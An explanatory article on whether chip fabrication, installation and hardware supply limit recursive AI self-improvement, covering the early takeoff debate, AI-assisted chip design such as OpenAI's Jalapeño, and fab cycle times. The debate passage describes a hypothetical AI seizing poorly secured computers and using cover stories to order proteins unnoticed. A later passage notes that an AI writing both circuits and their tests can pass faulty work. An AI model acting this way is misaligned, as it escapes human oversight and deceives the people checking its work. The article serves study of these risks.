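# Physical bottlenecks on recursive self-improvement: fabricating chips, installing compute and the limits of buying hardware

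## What hardware has to do with AI improving itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI develops better AI, which is then better at developing AI. If each round comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in what AI can do. Most writing on the idea is about software, because an AI that can write code and run experiments can change how its successor learns. But AI runs on chips, and chips come from factories that take years to build. How much this matters depends on how far AI can improve without new chips and how much a very capable AI could shorten the wait for them.

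### Good's argument and its missing step

The idea that AI could improve itself goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

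Every step in this argument is about design, but a better machine also has to be built. Building takes almost no resources when the improvement is a new program for the same computer. But if the improvement requires a faster computer, the argument depends on a premise that Good did not supply, namely that the machine can get enough of those computers made soon enough for the next round to begin.

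Good did consider hardware, but mostly its price. He estimated that simulating every neuron of a human being, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would raise more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, or about £100 million on the estimate he used. He also guessed that if a machine of ordinary human intellect were possible, one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. He came closest to the question of supply in an aside about a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He did not ask who would make the equipment or how long it would take to arrive.

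### What chips do for AI

Compute is the processing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI models. In training, a developer feeds data to a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Training the largest models keeps many thousands of chips busy for months. A trained model also needs compute for every word it produces. In recursive self-improvement, AI models do the research, so a company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher or let each copy think for longer. Experiments also need compute. Nobody knows whether a new training method works until someone tries it, usually on small models first and then on bigger ones, so a laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers but few chips would have a long queue of untested ideas.

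Better software can substitute for hardware up to a point. If a new algorithm does in one hour what used to take ten, the same machines can do ten times the work. Researchers therefore combine progress in software and chips into one measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplications and additions that can run at the same time. The best known are the GPUs of the American company Nvidia and Google's TPUs. Accelerators are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimetres across, each with room for a few dozen of the largest processors. A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the most important ones for AI. To print the finest patterns on wafers, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography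 machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. Manufacturers therefore place stacks of memory chips, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. A step called advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. The accelerators go into servers and the servers into a data centre, a building that gives thousands of them electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another.

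### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, fills in much of what Good left out. It divides AI self-improvement into three loops, each with its own delay between doing the work and getting better AI.

- **The software loop.** AI improves algorithms, data and training methods while the hardware stays the same. In the central case AI does all the research and engineering at a leading AI company. The main delay is the training of a new model, about three months, although improvements made to a model after its main training can arrive much sooner.
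- **The chip-technology loop.** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories turn out better chips. Fabs must first adopt the new technology, which takes months, and then make enough of the new chips to matter, which takes many months more.
- **The chip-production loop.** AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running more fabs, and in the full version they also mine and transport the raw materials. New fabs take years.

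These are averages over quite different kinds of work. According to Forethought, a new Nvidia chip design can often go into production without delay, whereas an improvement to an EUV machine has to wait until ASML builds the improved machine and a fab installs it. Advances in materials science can take even longer to reach a product. In chip production, speeding up the final assembly of a fab would bring results sooner than speeding up the whole chain of toolmaking that leads to EUV machines.

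The three writers expect AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate training data for it and watch their own staff do it. Quick results also give them a reason to start there. Chip research is harder to learn from outside because much of the knowledge is held by individual specialists, who pass it on from master to apprentice and do not work at AI companies. The tasks also vary more, and an AI cannot check its answers as easily when that takes a physical experiment. Chip production adds manual work all along the supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI to advance.

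The delays alone would produce much the same order. If AI became able to do software and chip research on the same day, several generations of better software could appear before the first improved chips left the fab. A company in a hurry would make the quick improvements first and turn to slower ones as those ran out, while looking for ways to shorten the delays. So the essay describes three explosions that build on one another: one from software alone, one from software and chip technology together, and a "full-stack" one that adds chip production. This order doesn't show whether any of the loops is strong enough to keep accelerating, and the essay gives different odds for each.

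Forethought counts chip technology as virtual work, like software, because its definition covers only the thinking that goes into better chips. In the same essay, Forethought acknowledges that hardware research needs physical experiments. An AI that did all the thinking at TSMC would still have to wait for test wafers, so the loop includes that wait as well as the months of manufacturing.

### The older debate

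In earlier arguments about an intelligence explosion, the people who expected the fastest one agreed that new chips were slow to make, so they expected AI to improve itself without them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the argument mathematically in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). An investor who spends the interest on a bond gets richer linearly (y = mt), while one who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets richer in proportion to what he already has (dy/dt = my), so his wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky thought an AI rewriting its own thinking would create a similar feedback loop, though he did not believe such equations could describe the real course of events. He expected that in most cases the process would either stall or turn into runaway growth.

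He gave new hardware a small role in this. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, he called hardware improvement "in some ways the least interesting factor" and was more interested in hardware that already existed. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. This AI then takes over poorly secured computers on the internet or rents a bigger cluster. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the planned improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement would also run on the added hardware.

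In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered what would happen if the researchers who make computers faster ran on those computers. If computers double in speed every 18 months with human researchers, then with researchers running on the computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not offer this as a forecast, but he thought it showed that faster researchers should make chips improve faster.

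The sum only works if every part of the delay shrinks along with thinking time. Suppose that six months of each cycle are physical work that no amount of thought can shorten. The gap between generations then falls towards six months but never below it. Progress would become three times as fast as before, but never infinitely fast. Yudkowsky recognised that fast-thinking researchers might soon be waiting on clumsy robotic hands. He answered that investment would go to whatever was causing the delay, and that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers limit progress more than their instruments do. He conceded that progress might still not be fast, even with better-directed investment.

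In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked his readers how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018. A reader who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel guessed in the comments that, with computers from ten years ahead, the company could go through its design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he said the manufacturing process needed a great deal of physical experiment, much of which would not go any faster. This is one man's rough guess, and he said he had never been a process designer, but his distinction between design and process is the one that matters for the chip-technology loop.

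Yudkowsky himself expected in 2013 that an AI would spread onto existing machines rather than wait for "Intel-style factories", which he compared to an investment with a very low rate of interest. By the time the easy gains ran out, he thought, it would be clever enough to bypass the factories. It would work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from laboratories by email, and use them to build molecular machinery that made better processors. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a limited version of the first step in 2020, when it largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, but chips still come from fabs. That does not refute Yudkowsky, who had a far more capable AI in mind, but the step from proteins to processors is plainly harder. He also allowed for a case he found difficult to analyse, in which the first advanced AI already occupies so much hardware that more is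 hard to find.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the effort and skill applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly it resists improvement. He argued that hardware recalcitrance is low at first, because twice the money buys twice the computers, and renting them in the cloud avoids the wait for delivery. An AI that starts on a desktop computer can therefore grow a thousandfold quite cheaply, while one that starts on a supercomputer cannot. Later, as AI takes up more of the world's computers, prices rise and further growth has to wait for investment in new fabs. Leading AI companies already use the largest data centres they can get, so they are well past the cheap stage. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Bostrom's definition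 of a fast takeoff as one that happens over "minutes, hours, or days". No fab makes a chip in that time, so a takeoff that fast would have to run on machines already in place.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, doubted that any one system could break away from the rest of the economy. Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, accused futurists of a bias towards self-sufficiency because they pictured small groups or single machines doing work that takes a worldwide division of labour. One of his examples was chips, which keep getting harder to shrink, and the work continues because a richer world can spend more on it. One group could race ahead of everyone else only if progress in its field depended solely on advances it could make by itself, and Hanson knew of no such technology.

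Hanson brought the essay into the debate and added a point about factories in *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008). Big plants are often cheaper to run than small ones, because a vessel's output grows with its volume while its cost grows more in line with its surface area. Producers often do not know exactly how they achieve their quality. In the comments, Hanson told Yudkowsky that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that a clever enough AI could invent cover stories and order its proteins by mail. Hanson answered that taking over the world might require "more than a few mail-order proteins".

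Of the three loops, Hanson's argument is weakest against software, where one company can own the code and the computers and needs its suppliers only when it wants more machines. The argument is strong against the chip loops. Forethought itself says an explosion through better chips would probably depend on the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An AI that wanted better chips would need the cooperation of companies in all five countries, or would have to reproduce what those companies know.

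### From a design to a running chip

To make a new accelerator, engineers first decide what the chip should do, lay out its circuits and check them by simulation. At tape-out they send the finished design to a fab, which takes months to build the circuits on wafers, layer by layer. Other factories make the high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then joins processors and memory, tests the result and ships it to companies that assemble servers. Crews install the servers in a data centre and connect them to the network and the cooling system. The servers can't run until the site has enough electricity, from the grid or its own generators.

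## Designing better chips with AI

Chip design is the part of hardware development that most resembles programming. Engineers do it on computers, can test most of it in simulation, and deliver the finished design as a file. AI should therefore be able to help with design before it can help inside a fab, and by late 2026 AI models had already changed circuits in at least one accelerator that has been built and works. The effect on the chip-technology loop depends on how much of the wait for a new chip is design time and how much better the new chip is.

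### From specification to first silicon

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip has to calculate, how fast, and on how much power. The architects who write it are partly guessing, because AI models will have changed by the time the chip is in use. AI can help them test designs in simulation, but people still make the main choices. Even in Redwood, one of the most automated accelerator projects of 2026, two human architects wrote the specification.

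Engineers then describe the circuit in register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as SystemVerilog, which defines what the circuit stores and computes at each clock tick. Language models write code well, and the companies that sell chip-design software report large gains. Synopsys says its AI agents reached checked RTL up to 50 times faster in one demonstration, and Cadence claims up to ten times the productivity on selected design and checking tasks. Wang (2026), an independent researcher, collected these claims in *Between Spark and Silicon* and warned against multiplying them together. Each vendor chose its own task and baseline, and none measured the time to deliver a whole chip.

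In verification, engineers check that the RTL does what the specification requires. They simulate the circuit on test inputs, or use formal methods to prove that a property holds in every case. AI now writes tests, attempts proofs and traces failures to their causes. Cadence described a case in which this cycle shrank from five weeks to under a day.

An AI may misread the specification and then write tests that share its mistake. If an engineer asks for a change that will "preserve throughput", that could mean one item of data on every clock cycle, or a certain average when data comes in bursts. An AI that picks the wrong meaning can produce a faulty circuit that passes all the tests it wrote. In Wang's example, an AI removes a delay from a buffer between two parts of a chip, and the new version passes a short test. But the test never makes the receiving side stop at an awkward moment. When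 that happens in use, the buffer accepts an item it has no room for and loses it. Wang proposes keeping the official tests and timing limits where the AI that writes the circuit can't edit them.

In the next step, physical layout, software translates the RTL into standard cells (small ready-made circuits such as logic gates), places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. Engineers judge a layout on the chip's power use, performance and area together. Commercial layout tools already use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to search for good settings.

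Google built a more ambitious system, later named AlphaChip, which learned to place a chip's large blocks, mostly memory. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months. Google used the system for its TPUs.

Other chip researchers disputed the result. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the method in 2023 and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power. Google's continued use of AlphaChip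 is decent evidence that it helps Google, but weaker evidence that it beats the best commercial tools, because outsiders can't compare them on Google's own designs.

After tape-out, the fab computes the patterns for the masks, the stencils used to print each layer of a chip. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made some of these computations 40 to 60 times faster, according to Wang, but the wafers still take just as long to move through the fab.

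When the first chips come back, engineers power them up, run software on them and test them at different voltages and temperatures. They often find faults. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, respondents reported that 14% of chip projects had succeeded with their first silicon and 75% had run late. Companies reported these figures themselves, and a software vendor sponsored the survey, but the results suggest that most projects need a respin, in which a corrected design goes through the fab again.

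Wang thinks avoiding respins could save more time than any faster tool. If 86% of projects need a respin and each respin takes six months (a round number for illustration), the average project loses about five months. AI that halved the failure rate would save about two and a half months per project, even if it didn't write code any faster. A careful check before tape-out can therefore shorten the whole project, even if the check itself is slow.

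### Jalapeño

The best-documented case of AI-assisted chip design is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which helps other companies design custom chips. Jalapeño is for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Because it wasn't designed to train new models, OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

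When OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip in June, it said that development had taken nine months. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) counted about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures are consistent if the design work itself began in early 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, designing such a chip usually takes one and a half to two years.

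AI deserves some of the credit for the difference, but nobody can say how much, because no second team built the same chip without it. OpenAI's engineers used its models to explore possible circuits and to shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. Broadcom also brought long experience and reused its existing circuits, which saves time on any project. Shan and colleagues take the speed as proof that AI is accelerating chip design, yet in the same passage they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally strong team.

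The changes to individual circuits are easier to attribute. OpenAI described them in a November 2026 technical report, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. According to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15% less area, with no loss of speed. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut standard-cell area by about 10% in the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic in a language model, and by about 13% in the vector unit, which handles the simpler operations in between. In August it had estimated the vector unit's saving at 8%. Tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

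AI also helped after the chips came back from fabrication. A new accelerator needs kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each part of a model on the chip, and writing them is slow, specialised work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and a coding model got three additional language models running well within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts.

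The schedule after tape-out gives less support to the idea of rapid self-improvement. Shan and colleagues report that by late August 2026 OpenAI had worked with actual silicon for only three months, so the first chips must have arrived about six months after tape-out. OpenAI plans to start deploying them by the end of 2026, and most of the output is scheduled for the end of 2027. Design therefore took nine months, first use is planned for 13 months after tape-out, and large numbers are due about two years after tape-out. If design had taken no time, OpenAI would reach first use in 13 months instead of 22, or 1.7 times as fast. AI might also shorten some of those 13 months, since they include testing and software.

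### Improving another company's chip

Jalapeño was a new chip from a new team, so its circuits may have had more room for improvement than usual. The designs of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, are a harder test because AMD's engineers had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. The best of the new versions improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by 14%. OpenAI says the collaboration took under five months to do work that would normally take about a year.

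AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. It also checked the models' changes to parts of its next flagship CPU, where the gains were below 10%.

The 14% is the top result for particular blocks, so the whole GPU will gain less. But AMD knows its own chips and had no reason to accept changes that made them worse, so its decision to manufacture the modified designs is better evidence than a benchmark score.

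### Chips designed almost entirely by AI

A few start-ups have gone further and let AI do nearly the whole design. Verkor gave its agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. The agent had a layout ready for manufacture twelve hours later, according to devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*. Its processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, where it performed about as well as a cheap Intel chip from 2010. The agent handled every design step from specification to layout, but the chip was vastly simpler than a modern accelerator.

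Redwood is closer to the hardware that AI runs on. Architect Labs, a Californian start-up, announced it in August 2026 as an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two architects specified the intended workload and the main constraints. The company's AI system then produced the RTL (the code that describes the chip's logic), tests, formal proofs, drivers and kernels in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system usually regenerated and rechecked the design within 48 hours.

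Nobody has manufactured Redwood yet, but a small version runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. According to a technical paper on the project, published in Chinese translation in 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, a small language model was running on it in the third week. This is good evidence that the logic works, but it doesn't show how the design would behave as its own chip, where heat, wire lengths and manufacturing defects matter.

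Architect Labs also says that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. This figure compares measurements of the Nvidia product with a projection of Redwood's performance if Samsung made it on a similar process. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

The company reports that its tests exercised over 95% of each block's code and functions, and that engineers found no bugs when they first moved the design onto the FPGA. High coverage means that the tests reached most of the design, but not that they checked for the right behaviour. One AI system wrote both the circuits and the tests, so Wang's worry about shared mistakes applies directly. Commercial checking tools and real hardware reduce that risk somewhat.

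*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a November case, the Frostbite processor design, which achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83 times. All of these tests took place before manufacture.

### How much time a faster design saves

Speeding up one part of a project helps only as much as that part mattered to begin with. If writing the circuit description takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, the project finishes only 1.23 times faster. Wang extends this reasoning to every stage of a chip project with the formula

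R = h + Σ (wᵢ / sᵢ)

Here R is the new duration as a share of the old one. Each stage i used to take a share wᵢ of the old duration and now runs sᵢ times faster. The term h is new overhead, such as keeping records of what the AI changed and which checks are still valid. The overall speed-up is 1/R. The formula assumes the stages follow one another, but in real projects they overlap.

Wang applies the formula to a chip taken from specification to a manufactured and tested device. He made up the inputs to show how the formula behaves, so they are neither measurements nor a forecast. His central scenario uses the following inputs.

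| Stage | Share of old time | Speed-up | New time, as share of old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit description | 15% | 4× | 3.75% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2× | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25× | 16% |
| Manufacturing and assembly | 20% | 1.03× | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished chip | 10% | 1.2× | 8.3% |
| New overhead | – | – | 3% |
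| **Total** | **100%** | **1.47×** | **68%** |

Writing circuits four times as fast and checking them twice as fast would make the whole project less than one and a half times as fast. A two-year project would take a little over 16 months.

A very capable AI might do much better than Wang's central scenario. Suppose it did all the design work instantly, so that the top three rows fell to zero, while his figures for manufacturing, testing and overhead stayed the same. R would be 0.194 + 0.083 + 0.03, or about 0.31. The two-year project would take about seven and a half months, a speed-up of about 3.3 times, which is the most that improvements in design alone could achieve.

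That ceiling depends almost entirely on the assumption that manufacturing and testing take only 30% of the original time. For Jalapeño, the period after tape-out was more than half of the time to first use, which is why the same calculation gave a factor of only 1.7. An accelerator that took three years to design and came back from the fab without faults would have a higher ceiling than Wang's. As designers get better, manufacturing makes up more of the remaining delay.

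Although each chip takes two years, companies can release them more often by overlapping projects. In August 2026, before it had deployed its first chip, OpenAI was well into designing its second and had started on a third. With enough overlap, a company could release a new chip every year, or even every few months. But overlap does less to speed up a feedback loop in which better chips produce AI that is better at designing chips, because the AI designing the second generation can't benefit from first-generation chips that are still in the fab.

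Very fast design would also make chips better suited to their work, an advantage the formula leaves out. Architects now commit to a design years before the chip runs anything, so they add general-purpose features in case AI models change. If design took a week, they could wait for the latest models and fit the chip to those, though fabrication would take just as long.

### What a better design is worth

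When every fab is busy, a better design can still add computing power by getting more work from each wafer. The area cut of about 10% in Jalapeño's matrix unit applies only to the standard cells in that unit, so it doesn't provide 11% more arithmetic from the same silicon. A chip also contains memory and circuits that move data. If the matrix and vector units filled half of the chip, a 10% saving in both would free 5% of its area. OpenAI used the space it saved to fit more computing power into the chip.

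Larger gains come from decisions about the whole chip. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to move as little data as possible, because a processor generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory. On three publicly available models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but the published numbers came from OpenAI and the tests covered only short, simple exchanges. They also consider Blackwell the wrong comparison, because Nvidia is already shipping its successor, Rubin. Compared with Nvidia's published results for Rubin, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt and about the same amount per dollar.

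The chip design that does the most work per watt may not do the most work per wafer. The revised version of Jalapeño, which was in the fab in August, has a peak of 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations per second on its main processor chip. A Rubin processor chip of similar size, made on the same TSMC process, reaches 17.5 quadrillion. Jalapeño gets about three quarters as much peak arithmetic from a similar area of silicon, but it is rated at 700 watts, compared with 900 to 1,150 for Rubin. That trade makes sense for OpenAI, whose scarcest resource is electricity. A company with spare electricity but too few wafers might choose differently, at least for work that depends on raw arithmetic.

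The improvements of 10% to 14% that OpenAI's models have found in particular circuits are small compared with ordinary progress in chips, though models can repeat such work across every block of every new chip. According to Shan and colleagues, a rack of Rubin chips does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a rack of early Blackwell chips did at a similar stage of software development. That gain combines a new architecture with faster memory and a newer manufacturing process.

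### Returns to hardware research

In the longer run, progress depends on how much chips improve when more research goes into them. Models of AI takeoff use a rough estimate that each doubling of cumulative research effort has produced about five doublings of computing performance per dollar. That is roughly a 32-fold improvement, a far larger return than in most industries.

Such a return would create a powerful feedback loop. If AI systems did all the hardware research on a fixed budget, their number would grow in line with performance per dollar. By the time they had doubled the total research ever done, the same budget would buy 32 times as many of them. The next doubling would require twice as much research, but 32 times as many systems would finish it in a sixteenth of the time. In general, if each doubling of total research brings r doublings of performance per dollar, each step takes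 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before. The loop accelerates whenever r is greater than one, and the five used here is well above that.

Like Yudkowsky's calculation about ever-faster computers, this one leaves out manufacturing. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take about three weeks, far less time than a wafer spends in the fab. The figure of five also comes from decades in which chipmakers were spending more and more on laboratories and test wafers as well as scientists. AI would multiply the scientists much more easily than the laboratories. Five is therefore probably too high for research that AI speeds up by thinking alone, although the true figure could be much lower and still be above one.

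Past returns also can't continue beyond what physics allows. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further chips' energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, can improve. For the current paradigm, they rely on the research group Epoch AI, which found room for an improvement of about 200 times.

Beyond that, the estimate uses a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so at room temperature no machine can erase more than about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result discards eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Rounding the total to ten bits per operation gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, which leaves room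 for an improvement of a little over six orders of magnitude. Jalapeño's figures are consistent with this, since 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 700 watts is about 2 × 10¹³ per joule, though its operations use simpler 4-bit numbers. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical accelerator that way.

Davidson and colleagues describe their estimates as rough. An improvement of 200 times is between seven and eight doublings. If each doubling of effort kept producing five doublings of improvement, as it has in the past, the world would reach the limit of the current paradigm before the total amount of chip research ever done had tripled. The comparison is loose, because one figure is about cost and the other about energy, but returns seem unlikely to stay near five for long. Either they fall well before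 the limit or researchers have to find a different kind of computer, which would need new manufacturing methods as well as a new design.

Much of the room for improvement within the current paradigm also depends on manufacturing. Better circuits and architectures can get more out of a fab's existing process, as Jalapeño did. To approach a 200-fold improvement, chipmakers would also need better wiring and smaller transistors that use less power, which engineers have to try out on test wafers.

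## How a chip is made and why it takes months

Factories take six or seven months to turn a finished accelerator design into a working chip. Most of that time is spent in the fab, where wafers wait for machines longer than they spend inside them. AI could speed up production most by shortening these waits, because physics and chemistry limit how fast the machines can work.

### From masks to finished accelerators

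When a company sends TSMC the design of a new accelerator, TSMC first needs dozens of masks. The features are so small that light spreads as it passes the edges of the pattern, so software distorts the shapes on each mask until the blurred light leaves the right pattern on the wafer. Computing a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time, according to NVIDIA (2024).

Blank wafers then move through the fab in lots of 25. For each layer, machines clean the wafers, deposit a thin film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine exposes the resist through the mask. Other machines etch away the film wherever the pattern leaves it uncovered, then strip off the remaining resist. Some layers also need a furnace, or a machine that fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Inspection tools check the result,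 and the process repeats for the next layer. The first layers form the transistors and the later ones form the metal wiring, which takes at least two masks per level.

Chips now need many more of these rounds than they once did. The MOS 6502, a 1975 processor, took seven masks and about 50 steps, according to an explainer on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. By 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association counted up to 1,400 steps, and NVIDIA (2026) described TSMC's process control as covering thousands of steps. Engineers expected chips of the 7-nanometre generation to need 80 to 85 masks if made without EUV machines, which can print in one exposure some patterns that otherwise take several.

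When the last layer is done, fine probes touch the contacts on every chip to test it. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, known as dies, and the factory throws away the ones that failed.

Memory makers have meanwhile been building the HBM. They etch holes through wafers of memory chips and fill them with copper, so signals can pass vertically between chips. They add tiny solder bumps, fix each wafer to a temporary carrier and grind its back until it is thin enough to stack. Then they pile the chips on a base die and seal the stack. According to Hsu's (2025) slides for the research firm TrendForce, bonding the layers one at a time, by pressing and heating each at over 300°C, takes longer than melting the solder throughout the stack at once.

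In advanced packaging, TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base of very fine wiring, then mounts this assembly on a larger board. A Blackwell accelerator contains two processor dies and eight memory stacks, joined by TSMC's CoWoS packaging process. After a final test, the accelerator is ready to ship.

Wafer processing typically takes 120 days for the newest chips, according to the best recent figure, from van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components estimates how long the later stages take. The memory figure is TrendForce's, from I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*.

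| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Wafer processing | about 120 days |
| Wafer test and cutting | 1–4 weeks |
| Advanced packaging, assembly and final test | about 8 weeks |
| **Total for the processor** | **26–29 weeks** |
| High-bandwidth memory, made in parallel | over 26 weeks |

The total leaves out the time needed to make the masks. It is consistent with Jalapeño, whose first chips arrived about six months after tape-out. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts die fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, which would bring the total to nearly eight months. In 2021, the industry association's figures were 12 weeks on average for wafer processing, 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips and up to 26 weeks for the whole process. The newest wafers take about 17 weeks, so the industry has not become noticeably faster since then.

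Memory can be the slowest part to make. The processor dies reach packaging 18 to 21 weeks after their wafers start, so if HBM still takes over 26 weeks, its makers have to start at least five weeks before TSMC does. A problem with any one part also delays the whole accelerator. In March 2026, Benzinga's *Nvidia Rubin GPU faces possible delay as HBM4 supply falls short* relayed a Taiwanese report that memory makers were redesigning a component of Rubin's memory, which could delay shipments by about three months. Nvidia reportedly cut back its first Rubin wafers and made more Blackwell chips instead.

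### Why wafers wait

Processing takes a minimum amount of time because films grow at a limited rate, furnaces must hold their temperature for a set period, and photoresist needs a certain dose of light. Engineers can look for quicker recipes, but they then have to show that the chips still work.

Chips spend the rest of the time waiting in queues. EmbeddedRelated illustrates this with a simulated factory that copies famous paintings. Each painting needs 82 minutes of machine time, and loading and conveyor belts bring the total to 94. When the factory runs at full speed, a painting takes over 123 minutes, because paintings pile up as machines stop for maintenance and work arrives unevenly.

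Wafers are delayed for many other reasons. They travel in lots of 25, so at a machine that handles one wafer at a time, each waits for the other 24. A furnace may process several lots together, so the first to arrive waits for the rest. The same lithography machines print many different layers, so lots at different stages queue for them. Breakdowns add to the delay. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* equates a 30% cut in downtime with about 15 hours saved per failure, which implies that an average failure stops a machine for around 50 hours.

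Waiting grows steeply as a factory approaches its capacity. A common approximation from queueing theory is

X = 1 + v × u / (1 − u)

Here X is the cycle time as a multiple of the minimum possible time, u is the share of capacity in use, and v measures how irregular the work is. If v is 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, a wafer takes twice the minimum time at 80% of capacity, 3.25 times the minimum at 90%, and 5.75 times at 95%.

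Fabs could therefore shorten their cycle times by starting fewer wafers. In this example, going from 95% of capacity to 80% would cut the cycle time by 65% and output by 16%. But fab owners have already paid for their expensive machines, and customers want every chip the fabs can make, so fabs accept long queues to keep the machines busy.

### Little's law

Little's law connects the number of wafers in a fab with the time each one spends there:

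wafers in process = output rate × cycle time

A fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of four months has 400,000 wafers in process. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 wafers on its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month. If each took four months, over half a million were in process at once.

"Faster chipmaking" can mean a shorter cycle time or a higher output, and the law also shows that the first can change without the second. If better scheduling halved the cycle time in the first example, a new design would come out two months sooner and only 200,000 wafers would be in process, but the fab would still finish 100,000 wafers a month. For the chip-technology loop, a shorter cycle time makes improvements arrive earlier, but a bigger supply of chips requires higher output or more computing power per wafer.

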